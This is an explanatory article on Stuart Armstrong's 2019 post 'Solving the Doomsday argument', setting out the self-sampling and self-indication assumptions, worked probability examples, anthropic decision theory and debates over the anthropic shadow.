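# Stuart Armstrong's "Solving the Doomsday argument"

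## The Doomsday argument and the two rules that decide it

The Doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live. It treats a low birth rank, meaning an early position in the order of all human births, as evidence that the total will be small. People alive today have fairly ordinary birth ranks if humanity dies out in the next few centuries, but belong to a minute first fraction of the species if it goes on to fill the galaxy. Supporters conclude that fewer humans will ever live than we would otherwise think, and that extinction is more likely than we would judge from wars, asteroids and diseases alone.

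On 17 January 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a short post, *Solving the Doomsday argument*, on the discussion site LessWrong. Armstrong argues that the Doomsday argument fails once one specifies exactly which question it should answer. The post assumes familiarity with a dispute, by then thirty years old, about anthropic reasoning, which concerns what follows from the fact that one exists and is the observer one is. Two rival rules for such reasoning lead to opposite conclusions about whether the argument works.

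### Origins and versions

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but passed it on mostly through lectures. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of it, set it out clearly in print in 1989 and became its most prolific defender. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007), Carter dates the prediction to about 25 years earlier and cites a 1983 paper.

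The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently developed a version based on durations and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If there is nothing special about the moment at which you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its lifetime, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species about 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom's main complaint is that the argument uses no other information. For example, someone who knows of a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not predict its future from its age.

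Leslie's version can include such information. It starts with the probability of early extinction that the ordinary evidence supports, then raises it because of one's birth rank. Early extinction becomes more likely than before, but may still be unlikely. A small total number of humans also doesn't have to mean a catastrophe. Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, allows for a gradual and perhaps controlled decline in population, which could spread a modest number of future births over a long time.

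In the comments under the 2019 post, Armstrong similarly distinguishes two versions of the argument. In one, "we should roughly be in the middle" of all human births. In the other, our birth rank is less likely if many more people are still to come. The first is a forecast that counts against a very distant end and, as one reader pointed out, against a very early one too. The second compares specific hypotheses about the total number of births and gives a factor for adjusting their odds. Armstrong mainly meant the second, and the arithmetic below applies to that version.

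### The urns

Defenders of the Doomsday argument usually compare it to drawing a numbered ball from an urn. In Bostrom's version, Mr. Simpson faces two identical urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1 upward. He picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball at random from it, and gets number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so he should now be 99.999% sure that he picked the small urn. Defenders then ask why a birth rank should be treated any differently from the number on the ball.

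An obvious objection is that nobody drew us from an urn. Bostrom replies in the book's next chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, that the reasoning needs no physical lottery or "time-travelling stochastic stork". He says it needs only a view about which probabilities are reasonable for someone with no grounds for expecting one position over another. Carter argues that people who refuse to spread their prior probability over other comparable people draw an artificial line between themselves and everybody else.

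Another argument for the Doomsday reasoning is how often it would be right. If every human who ever lives guesses "I am not among the first tenth of all humans", nine tenths of them will be right, however long the species lasts. A Cro-Magnon who made the guess might well have been wrong, but Bostrom does not count that against the method, since any probabilistic method gives some of its users the wrong answer.

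Bostrom, however, points out a weakness in the comparison. Simpson could have held the ball for a minute before looking at its number, and we know what Simpson ought to have thought during that minute. It is much harder to describe a person who has all of our evidence about the future of humanity but no idea of their own place in human history. Without such a case, someone who does not share the defender's probabilities for birth ranks has no obvious reason to adopt them.

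### A worked example under the self-sampling assumption

Suppose there are two possible histories, a small world in which 200 billion humans ever live and a large world in which 20 trillion do. The two are equally likely before you take into account your own birth rank, which is about 108.5 billion. Armstrong's post uses the same rank and even odds, but its small world ends "within the next 200 billion people, say" and it gives no figure for the large one.

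The argument also needs the probability of having that rank in each world. Here defenders rely on what Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. For now, that class is all humans, past and future. The small world has 200 billion positions, each equally likely to be yours, so the chance of any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion. In the large world it is 1 in 20 trillion, so your rank is 100 times more likely in the small world.

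Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. One multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence in that case, then divides by the sum over both cases:

P(small | rank) = (1/2 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (1/2 × 1/200 billion + 1/2 × 1/20 trillion) = 100/101

The probability of the small world has risen from 50% to about 99%. The result is the same for any rank low enough to occur in both worlds, so it doesn't matter that estimates of the rank differ considerably. Bostrom's chapters, for example, use 60 billion.

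The result depends on the prior. The rank multiplies the odds of the small world by 100, so a prior of 5% rises to about 84%, while a prior of one in a thousand rises to only 9%. Considering just two possible sizes for the world is also a drastic simplification. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz spreads the prior evenly over every total from 1 up to an enormous limit. After the update, a total of exactly 100 billion is a thousand times likelier than a total of exactly 100 trillion, but there are so many more large totals that the result is hardly alarming. Schwarz still thinks there is a real puzzle, and gives a case with only two possibilities. A device will either kill everyone or secure our survival for millions of years, depending on whether some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. Even odds seem right for the digit, but the same reasoning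 from birth rank would make us almost certain that it is the fatal one.

### The self-indication assumption

The best-known reply accepts that your rank is evidence for the small world but adds that your existence is evidence for the large one. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from all possible observers, so your existence favours worlds with more observers like you. Bostrom, who also named this assumption, treats it as an extra weighting applied before SSA, while later writers mostly treat it as a rival rule. The calculations here give the same result either way.

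The large world has 100 times as many people in it. Before you consider your rank, then, SIA moves the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favour of the large world, and the small world drops to a probability of 1/101. Now comes the rank. It is 100 times likelier in the small world, exactly as before, so the odds return to even:

P(small | existence and rank) = (1/101 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (1/101 × 1/200 billion + 100/101 × 1/20 trillion) = 1/2

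The two shifts cancel because each depends only on the number of people. Counting places gives the same result. Each world contains exactly one person with rank 108.5 billion, so learning that you are that person cannot favour either world.

The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks first suggested a reply of this kind in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, then proved that the cancellation is exact for any prior distribution over the total, not just in the simplified two-world case. Weighting by existence multiplies the probability of a total N by N, and learning one's birth rank divides it by N, so the only net effect is to rule out totals smaller than the rank. They compare this to two roads, one with many more houses than the other. A house picked at random from all the houses is probably on the long road. But each road has only one house that is fifth from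 the north end, so if you learn that the house is in that position, it is equally likely to be on either road.

Kopf and colleagues do not claim to have proved the Doomsday argument absolutely wrong, because the result depends on what "equally likely beforehand" means. It can mean that a history with 200 billion people is as likely to occur as one with 20 trillion, or that you are as likely to find yourself in the one as in the other. The Doomsday shift is correct under the second meaning, but under the first, which they consider more basic, no shift remains. Dieks (2007), in *Reasoning about the future*, similarly argues that the probabilities we ordinarily give to extinction already reflect our knowledge that we live at this stage of history. Adjusting them again for birth rank would presumably count the same fact twice.

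### Which kind of lottery

The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, treats choosing between the rules as choosing between two experiments. You are one of a very large pool of volunteers. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. In the first experiment, she picks everyone at random from the pool. Finding yourself in a room is then strong evidence for tails, which made your selection 100 times as likely, and learning that your room number is between 1 and 10 brings you back to even odds. In the second experiment, she has promised you a room however the coin lands. Being in a room is then no evidence about the toss, and a number between 1 and 10 leaves you about 99% sure of heads.

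Nobody disputes the answer in either experiment, only which experiment resembles being born. Olum chooses the first, because the second guarantees one participant a place, and the others cannot all have that guarantee. If a thousand people are in rooms, most of them had no guaranteed place. Applying the second experiment to human history would require each of us to suppose that we were bound to exist while most other people were not.

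Leslie replies, in a passage Kopf and colleagues quote, that birth is not a lottery of this sort. A volunteer who is not chosen still exists and can notice not being chosen. But there are no "immaterial souls" waiting for bodies, whose chances would improve with the number of bodies. Bostrom similarly argues that you could never have learned that you do not exist, so the sample can only come from people who do. Bostrom also worries about cases where people do not know their rank. Nothing then cancels the extra weight that SIA gives to populous worlds, and a philosopher could settle an open question in cosmology by reasoning alone.

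SSA has its own difficulty because it requires a choice of reference class. In an extreme example from Bostrom, the class is everyone born on the day you were born or later. You are then among its first members and should expect the end almost at once. Leslie thought that one could choose the class to suit the question and adjust the prior to compensate, but for any given prior, different classes still yield incompatible predictions. Olum adds a case in which a coin toss creates ten humans on heads, and the same ten plus 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are one of the humans. SSA makes heads nearly certain if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, but gives it a chance of 1/2 if they don't. Under SIA the chance is 1/2 either way, so there is no need to decide whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to count.

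This looks to me-free arithmetic like a point for SIA, though some recent work disputes how serious the problem is.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue that the choice of reference class doesn't matter if one uses proportions instead of head counts, provided the class is large enough for the question.

### The dispute in 2019

Neither rule had won general acceptance by the time Armstrong wrote. Bostrom reports meeting over a hundred objections to the Doomsday argument, many of them inconsistent with one another, and rejects SIA along with the rest. Yet he thinks the argument ultimately fails, for reasons involving the choice of reference class. Dieks (2001) calls the argument "formally valid, but ineffective". In the same year as Armstrong's post, Lampton (2019) attacked it on other grounds in *Doomsday*, partly for assuming that a person's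 place in a ranked series of people can count as random. Brewer and colleagues have since defended the penalty that SSA places on large totals against critics who would use a birth rank only to rule out totals below it.

The two camps agree on the arithmetic. The small world has a probability of 100/101 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA. Armstrong opens his post by taking both results as known, and asks what question each one answers.

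## Armstrong's answer: two questions with two correct answers

Armstrong proposes that SSA and SIA correctly answer two different questions, and that the Doomsday argument goes wrong by using the answer to one as if it settled the other. In *Solving the Doomsday argument*, he makes the questions exact by replacing probability with counting. He imagines the whole of human history running again and again, equally likely each time to turn out small or large. Every probability then becomes a proportion, and one has to state what it is a proportion of.

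### Counting people

Armstrong first asks what proportion of the people with birth rank 108.5 billion live in a small world. Suppose history runs 20 trillion times as a small world of 200 billion people, and another 20 trillion times as a large world of 20 trillion people. (The number of runs is arbitrary, chosen to keep the later figures whole.) Every run contains exactly one person with that rank, so 20 trillion of them live in small worlds and 20 trillion in large ones. The proportion is therefore 1/2.

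This is the SIA answer. A reader objected that the odds should be even before you know your rank and shift towards the small world afterwards. Armstrong replied that under SIA you start out nearly certain of a large world, and that learning your rank, "to your great surprise", brings you back to even odds.

*SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence* (Armstrong, 2021) argues that this starting point is not an arbitrary preference for crowded worlds. If a universe contains no exact duplicates of you, SIA amounts to the update that an outside observer would make on learning that you exist. The observer multiplies each theory's prior probability by the probability of your existence under that theory, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A larger population makes a theory more probable only if it would have made your existence more likely. In the running example it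 would not, because the small and large worlds can share the same history up to the present, and the trillions of people who may come later have no effect on whether you were born. An outside observer who learned that you exist, with your rank and your memories, would therefore have no reason to move from even odds.

### Picking people at random

To get the SSA answer, Armstrong considers only the universes in which a randomly selected human has birth rank 108.5 billion, and asks what proportion of those are small. Using the same runs, we can pick one human at random from everyone who ever lives in each. In a small world, the chance of picking the person with that rank is 1 in 200 billion, so it happens in about 100 of 20 trillion runs. In a large world, the chance is 1 in 20 trillion, so it happens in about one run out of the same number.

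| | Small worlds | Large worlds | Proportion small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of history | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 1/2 |
| People with birth rank 108.5 billion | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 1/2 |
| Runs in which a random pick has that rank | about 100 | about 1 | about 100/101 |

Armstrong imagines a time traveller who chooses people at random from all of space and time. If the traveller chooses you, that is bad news about the future, because any one person is more likely to be chosen when there are fewer people to choose from.

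If the traveller exists and does not choose you, that must be slightly good news. Otherwise the visit could only make you more pessimistic, and you should have been more pessimistic already. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of your possible later opinions, weighted by how likely each is, must equal your current opinion. In the running example, you start with a 50% probability for the small world. The chance that the traveller picks you is about 2.5 in a trillion, and being picked would raise the small world's probability to 99%. If you are not picked, it falls by a little over one part in a trillion, so the expected change is zero.

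In real life, nobody has picked you. You have a birth rank because everybody has one, and in every run of history, long or short, somebody has your rank and can wonder about doom. Armstrong concludes that the Doomsday argument fails in the "classical non-time-travel situation", where people are asking about those who share their rank, not about the results of a lottery.

Mr. Simpson's urn is like the time traveller's case, because Simpson actually draws a ball. Armstrong's counts show what would follow if there were a lottery and what follows if one counts the people in our position, but they do not refute Bostrom's reply that the argument needs no physical lottery. Armstrong's conclusion also depends on the claim that someone who worries about human extinction means to ask about the people in our position. The 2019 post contains little argument for that claim beyond the contrast with the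 time traveller.

### Why the second question needs a lottery

A companion post from the same day, *The questions and classes of SSA*, gives some support for the claim. In it, Armstrong tries to find a natural wording for the question that SSA answers and does not quite succeed. His example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about self-location. Experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake Beauty once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, she never knows which day it is.

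Half of the universes in which Beauty wakes are tails universes, which matches the probability of 1/2 that SSA gives to tails. If Beauty is then told that it is Monday, SSA lowers the probability of tails, because Monday is her only waking if the coin landed heads and one of two if it landed tails. The proportion of tails universes among those with a Monday waking is still 1/2, because both kinds of universe have one. To reproduce SSA, Armstrong has to ask about universes in which a *randomly selected* waking falls on a Monday, a wording he says feels less natural than the others. A third of those are tails universes, though Armstrong gives the figure as 1/4, which is the probability of tails and Monday together.

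The same thing happens with birth ranks. Half of the worlds that contain a person with rank 108.5 billion are small, so counting worlds instead of people makes no difference by itself. The Doomsday result appears only when one person is picked at random from each world's population.

A random pick also needs a pool to pick from, so Armstrong treats the reference class as part of the question. A traveller who picks from all humans and one who picks from all primates are asking different questions, so they can get different odds without contradiction. A traveller who picked only from people with exactly your experiences would find you in every run, so you could learn nothing about the future from being picked. Armstrong sees only two classes as natural in their own right: everything that has ever existed, and the beings whose experiences are indistinguishable from yours. The usual Doomsday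 argument needs the class of all humans, which is neither of these.

### The general claim

Armstrong had announced the wider thesis three days earlier, on 14 January 2019, in *Anthropic probabilities*. In its example, a small universe with one copy of you and a large universe with N copies are equally likely, and the experiment repeats many times. If you ask what proportion of your copies are in large universes, the answer is N/(N+1), since large universes contain N copies for every one in a small universe. This is the figure SIA gives. If you ask what proportion of the universes are large, the answer is 1/2, which is the figure SSA gives.

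With N = 100, counting copies makes a large universe about 99% likely. The same rule left the odds even when applied to birth ranks, because each world has only one person with your birth rank.

Armstrong adds a third question, about the proportion of universes with an *exact* copy of you that are large. Suppose each copy watches its own series of random coin tosses. At the start all the copies are identical, so every universe contains an exact copy of you and the proportion is 1/2. After one toss, a small universe has only an even chance of containing someone who saw what you saw, while a large universe with 100 copies almost certainly contains one, so the proportion rises to about 2/3. After three tosses it is about 8/9, and it levels off near 100/101. This is the answer under full non-indexical conditioning, the rule that you should take account of everything you have observed, however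 irrelevant. Armstrong considers it a defect that the answer changes in a predictable direction as irrelevant observations come in.

The other two questions also have problems. The proportion of universes depends on who counts as a version of you, and the proportion of copies can shift over time if the number of identical copies is going to change. Armstrong suggests that the debate has gone on so long because none of the exact questions matches a simple, stable idea of anthropic probability.

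The thesis reversed Armstrong's earlier position that questions about anthropic probability had no answer. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) proposed looking for the best action without assigning such probabilities, and its 2017 revision describes probability as "the wrong tool". One reason given there is a mismatch that the 2019 posts also discuss. Suppose Beauty goes through the experiment 100 times, with 50 heads and 50 tails, and guesses "tails" at every waking. She gets 100 of her 150 guesses right, or two thirds, but she is right in only 50 of the 100 experiments. Armstrong concluded that long-run frequencies, the easiest way to give a probability its meaning, break down in such cases. By 2019, Armstrong thought that both frequencies were well defined and that people had been arguing over which one to call the probability.

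### Two meanings of "probability"

Armstrong (2021) gave the fullest statement of his answer in *Anthropics*, published on 6 May that year. He explains why the two questions are easy to confuse, starting with a case in which they agree. You drive into a dark tunnel, something diverts you into one of two lanes, and the radio announces that there are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. Your chance of being in the left lane is 1%. You can get this figure by pooling all the drivers who might be in such a tunnel, in any possible universe, and finding what fraction of them are on the left. You get the same figure if you work out the share of left-lane drivers within each universe, average it over the universes, and compare it with the average share of drivers in the tunnel.

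Next, a godlike AI builds the tunnel and tosses a fair coin. It creates one person on heads and 99 on tails. You wake up in the tunnel and wonder whether the coin landed heads. Lumping all the possible people together still gives 1%. Averaging the shares within each universe gives 50% if nobody exists outside the tunnel. The figure drops to about 34% with one outsider and about 9% with ten, and it approaches 1% with an enormous number. This dependence on outsiders is the reference class problem again. The two methods give different answers when the number of people depends on what you want to find out, which hardly ever happens in ordinary life but does in the Doomsday argument.

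Averaging shares serves the same purpose that the time traveller served in 2019, because the chance of randomly picking someone of a certain kind equals that kind's share of the population.

Armstrong then applies the distinction to a simple version of the argument. By definition, 90% of the humans in each universe are among its last 90%. The supposed conclusion is that we have a 90% probability of being among them, and so humanity has a 90% probability of ending before its total reaches ten times the number born so far. (Armstrong writes 100 times, apparently a slip.) This is a forecast like Gott's, without two specific hypotheses to compare. Armstrong objects that "probability" changes meaning halfway through, from a proportion of the people within each universe to a proportion of the universes in which people like us find themselves.

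Numbered rooms make the shift visible. The AI now creates a world of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, each with probability 1/4, and fills the rooms in order from number 1. In every world that has any people, 90% of them are in its last nine tenths. But the occupants of a particular room are in a different position, as one can see by taking each of the four worlds once and going through the rooms:

| Room number | Sizes of world that have such a room | Proportion of its occupants in the last nine tenths of their world |
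|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 to 10 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 1/3 |
| 11 to 100 | 100, 1,000 | 1/2 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Armstrong uses room 100 as an example. Its occupant is in the last nine tenths of a world of 100 people, but in the first tenth of a world of 1,000. The two worlds are equally likely, so the occupant has a 1/2 chance of being in the last nine tenths. Across all the rooms, 999 of the 1,110 people are in the last nine tenths of their world, which is 90% as expected, but no room's occupants have a 90% chance of being there.

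This matters for the defence that nine tenths of all humans would be right to guess "I am not among the first tenth". They would be, but most of the correct guesses in the example come from people in high-numbered rooms, who can only be in the largest world. Half of those who make the guess in room 100 are wrong. We are like someone who has seen the number on the door, because we know roughly what our birth rank is. A defender of SSA can answer that the occupant of room 100 should be 10/11 sure of being in the smaller world, since a random pick from each world would land on that room ten times as often in the smaller one. That answer is consistent, but the random pick is a separate assumption that does not follow from the 90% success rate.

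Armstrong's last illustration is a gambling game. You stake some coins, and with probability 0.9 you get back ten times as many. Otherwise you lose them all. You keep staking everything until you lose. If you start with one coin and win twice, you have 100 coins, 90 of which you have just won. If you lose the next round, 90% of all the coins you ever had were lost the first time you staked them. The same holds however many times you win before losing, even though the chance of losing any given stake was never more than 10%.

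As a human parallel to the game, suppose that the population grows tenfold from each period to the next, and that each period carries a 10% risk of extinction. If humanity survives the first period, about nine tenths of all the people who ever live will be alive in the final period, whenever that comes. The people of any one period would still be wrong to put their own risk at 90%. We are assuming the 10% risk here, whereas we don't know humanity's actual risk and want to find it out. But the example shows that most of a population can live near the end even if the end is unlikely at any particular time.

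## What it means for judging and acting on extinction risk

Suppose that everything we know about wars, asteroids and diseases gives the small world a probability of 1%. Under SSA, your birth rank raises the odds from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of about 50%. Under Armstrong's answer, the probability stays at 1%. The 2019 post barely discusses risk estimates, but its argument implies this difference.

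Even the 50% figure is about the number of future births and gives no date for extinction. In the small world, 91.5 billion people are still to be born. That would take about 700 years at roughly 130 million births a year, which is close to the present rate, and longer if the population shrinks. The 2017 version of Armstrong's paper on anthropic decision theory describes the argument as predicting extinction within a few generations, a stronger claim than these numbers support.

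The argument also does little to favour an immediate end over a later one. We can add a third possible history, in which humanity dies out in about a decade after 110 billion births, and set the priors at 1% for this history, 49% for the small world and 50% for the large one. SSA divides each prior by that history's total population and rescales the results. The probability of the ten-year history rises only to about 3.5%, while the small world's rises to about 95.5% and the large world's falls to 1%. Nearly all the probability that the large world loses goes to the small world, which has seven centuries left.

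### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong's earlier treatment of the problem, anthropic decision theory (ADT), leaves out the disputed probabilities. An ADT agent uses the probabilities that an outsider would give to each possible world, its own values, and what it knows about how other agents' choices are connected with its own. Armstrong calls a belief about how several agents' choices are related a "self-confirming linking" if it comes true when all the agents hold it. Two identical agents will reason in the same way, so the belief that they will choose alike comes true, while the belief that they will choose differently does not. An ADT agent accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then picks the action with the best expected result.

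In the Sleeping Beauty problem, suppose Beauty can pay x pounds at every waking for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. She knows she will make the same decision at every waking. If she cares about the total gain across her wakings, her gain on tails counts twice, and her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2. She should buy at any price below 67p. If she cares about the average gain per waking, her expected gain is ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, and she should buy only below 50p. Someone watching her buy might infer that she gives tails a probability of 2/3 in the first case, as under SIA, and 1/2 in the second, as under SSA, but she uses a probability of 1/2 in both calculations.

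The reference class problem has a counterpart here. If Beauty averages over her wakings and one outsider, her limit rises to about 57p. With ten outsiders it is about 65p, and it approaches 67p as more are added. Whom to include now depends on whom she cares about, and people can reasonably differ on that.

### Doomsday behaviour without belief in doom

Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarians want to maximise average wellbeing. Armstrong (2017) shows in *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* that average utilitarians will act somewhat as if they believed the Doomsday argument.

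Let p be the probability that humanity survives, Ω the total number of humans who ever live if it does, and ω the smaller total if it does not. Consider a fixed benefit that arrives whatever happens. An average utilitarian divides it by the total population, so its expected value is (1 − p)/ω + p/Ω. If the same benefit arrives only when humanity survives, it is worth p/Ω. A total utilitarian would not divide by anything, and would value the conditional benefit at p times the certain one. So an onlooker who mistook the average utilitarian for a total utilitarian would read the ratio of the two values as a probability of survival:

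p′ = (p/Ω) ÷ [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω]

With p = 1/2 and the populations of the small and large worlds, p′ is 1/101, which is exactly the probability that SSA gives to the large world. With p = 99%, both are about 50%. They match because SSA divides each world's probability by its population, and the average utilitarian divides each benefit by the same number.

The distortion affects only benefits that depend on survival. If survival makes no difference to the total population, p′ equals p. The agent's bets on unrelated events also reflect its actual probabilities. With even odds of survival, an average utilitarian would value a coupon that pays on an unrelated coin toss about 50 times as highly as one that pays the same amount if humanity survives. The two events are equally likely, but the coin toss may pay out in a world with a small population, where the payment raises the average more.

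Armstrong concludes that "there is no actual increased risk". The average utilitarian thinks survival is as likely as the total utilitarian does, but places less value on benefits shared among trillions of people. When a reader asked whether we should still behave as if the risk were higher, Armstrong replied that consistent average utilitarians should and total utilitarians should not. For selfish people, the answer depends on what they count as themselves. In Beauty's situation, someone who values only their own physical continuation bets like a total utilitarian, while someone who would be equally content for a psychologically identical person to exist in their place bets like an average utilitarian.

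The formula can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, because it covers benefits that depend on survival when the agent cannot affect survival. Prevention changes how many people will live, and an average utilitarian's interest in that depends mostly on whether the additional people would be happier than average. Armstrong had met this difficulty in 2015 and avoided it by considering saving instead. Suppose each generation can consume a resource or leave it to the next, for whom it will be worth r times as much. Let s be the chance that there is a next generation, and suppose each generation multiplies the number of humans ever born by q. A total utilitarian saves if sr is greater than 1, while an average utilitarian, thinking one generation ahead, saves only if sr/q is greater than 1. With s = 0.9, r = 1.5 and q = 2, the total utilitarian saves and the average utilitarian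 consumes, although both give the next generation a 90% chance of existing.

ADT therefore shows that values alone can produce doomsday-like behaviour, but it does not show that nobody should hold the doomsday belief. Someone who thinks there is a correct probability of being one observer or another will feel that Armstrong has changed the subject, as some journal reviewers apparently did. Armstrong says that seven philosophy journals rejected the paper, partly because reviewers "were committed to a probability view of anthropics".

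### Learning from past survival

Even if we learn nothing new about extinction from our birth rank, Armstrong thinks we can still learn from our record of surviving past dangers in the ordinary way. Suppose you go into a bunker in 1956, unsure whether the Cold War is stable, with a 25% chance of nuclear war, or unstable, with a 75% chance. You come out in 2020 and find there was no war. The probability of this was 75% if the Cold War was stable and 25% if it was unstable, so the odds shift 3:1 towards stability. If you began at even odds, you should now be 75% sure that the Cold War was stable.

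The bunker example may avoid the hard part, because someone in a bunker might have lived to see a war. Another of Armstrong's examples removes that possibility. A coin is equally likely to be fair, biased 3/4 towards heads, or biased 3/4 towards tails. Someone tosses it and covers it, you eat a cake, and then you see that the coin landed tails. The three kinds of coin now have probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the chance of tails on the next toss is 7/12. You then learn that the cake would have been poisoned if the coin had landed heads. You could never have seen heads, but the poison doesn't change the estimate, because if many people went through the experiment and the survivors tossed their coins again, about 7/12 of those tosses would land tails.

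### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the geological record leaves out the worst disasters, because nobody can find evidence that a past disaster killed all their ancestors. They conclude that survivors who rely on this record will underestimate future risk.

In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability 1/2, and humanity survives an eruption with probability 1/10. Among 20 such planets, we would expect ten to have an eruption, and people to survive on only one of those ten. That leaves 11 planets with observers, one of which has an eruption in its past. Survivors relying on their historical records would therefore estimate the probability of an eruption at 1/11, when the true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier,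 and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues think we should place no confidence in estimates based on the historical record.

They apply this to asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares, where estimates rely on traces left on Earth. It matters less where there is evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's history. For example, astronomers can use the motions of nearby stars to estimate the chance that a passing star will disrupt the solar system.

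The arithmetic is right, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it solves the wrong problem. It gives the frequency that survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate. But survivors know the frequency and want to estimate the rate, and their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, because dangerous planets have few survivors.

Suppose a record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which was not fatal. Compare true eruption rates of 1/2 and 1/11 per period, keeping the 1/10 chance of surviving each eruption. Life gets through all 11 periods with a probability of about 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one, so survival alone favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among planets where life survives, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković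 and colleagues describe. Together, these two factors favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Ignoring the danger and treating the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses gives the same figure, because once the number of eruptions is fixed, the chance of surviving them does not depend on the eruption rate.

The anthropic shadow is intuitive partly because it resembles other kinds of biased sampling, such as fishing with a wide-meshed net, where catching only big fish teaches you nothing about the small ones. But Thomas points out that the size of the mesh usually doesn't depend on what is in the pond, while how long life has lasted depends a great deal on how dangerous the planet is. A better comparison is a group of people chosen when young who all live to 100. Their survival would be good evidence about their diet, though you would learn very little from a group chosen because they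 had already reached 100.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose own planet is in no danger and who studies the Earth's record. Jill could have found that a supervolcano had wiped out the Earthlings, while Jack, an Earthling, could not. They know the same facts, except that each knows which of the two they are. That difference gives Jack no reason to estimate a different rate from Jill's. A defender of the Doomsday argument might object that even Jill should not start from the ordinary chances, because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Thomas replies that we should be able to reason about chance in the ordinary way without first having a theory of how many people will exist as a result of a coin toss, but acknowledges that this is likely to be controversial.

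The same criticism applies to estimates of humanity's natural extinction rate. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried in 2019 that observers might need a long history before they could exist, and that this would weaken the evidence. According to Thomas, such a requirement would not weaken the evidence at all. That is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, but we can learn little from it about technologies that have existed for only a few decades.

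Rejecting the anthropic shadow does not require SIA. In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Taylor (2023) considers a Cold War that would cause extinction with a probability of 99% if the underlying risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. SSA starts with a 50% probability of high risk, and SIA with about 44%, since worlds that end early have fewer people. But once people learn that they live after the Cold War, both rules give odds of 90:1 in favour of low risk. The rules can disagree only if the remaining possible worlds have different total populations, and here they all have two billion people.

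Under this condition, the Doomsday argument applies again. If the low-risk world would eventually have 200 billion people and the high-risk world only two billion, SSA would divide the odds favoring the low-risk world by 100, from 90:1 to 0.9:1, cancelling the evidence of low risk from having survived. SIA would leave the odds at 90:1. Supporters of SSA can therefore reject the anthropic shadow and still expect early extinction.

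Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* had earlier made much the same case as Thomas, though with less confidence. Crisford also found a way to rescue the anthropic shadow effect, but it required many inhabited worlds and a strange, hard-to-define reference class.

Another defence of ordinary updating is based on what the victims would have known. Suppose you take one of two roads through a forest, aware that one of them may contain a trap, and come out safely. If the trap had been on your road, you would have seen it go off and had a moment to realise what was happening. At that moment, the doomed traveller and the safe one are both alive and have evidence to update on. What happens to the doomed traveller afterwards can't change what the safe one ought to think. Otherwise your estimate would depend on whether the explosion killed its victim instantly, and you would have to revise it on learning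 that the trap had been visible from the previous bend.

The same reasoning covers nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Vasily Arkhipov stopped a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If it had fired, some people would still have been alive the next day to know that a war had begun. Those who woke to peace should therefore have treated that peace as ordinary evidence about the risk of nuclear war, and so should anyone who later learned of it from them. The argument is weaker for disasters that happened before there were any observers, because it has to rely on a hypothetical witness, such as a machine in orbit that could have recorded the planet's history whether or not life appeared.

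### A different doomsday argument

SIA cancels the increase in estimated extinction risk from the original Doomsday argument, but it may raise the estimate for a different reason. We see no sign of other civilisations, so some obstacle, known as the Great Filter, seems to prevent lifeless planets from giving rise to civilisations that spread across the galaxy. We are already past the filter if it comes early, perhaps because life rarely starts, but if it comes late, most civilisations like ours fail before spreading. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that SIA makes a late filter more likely.

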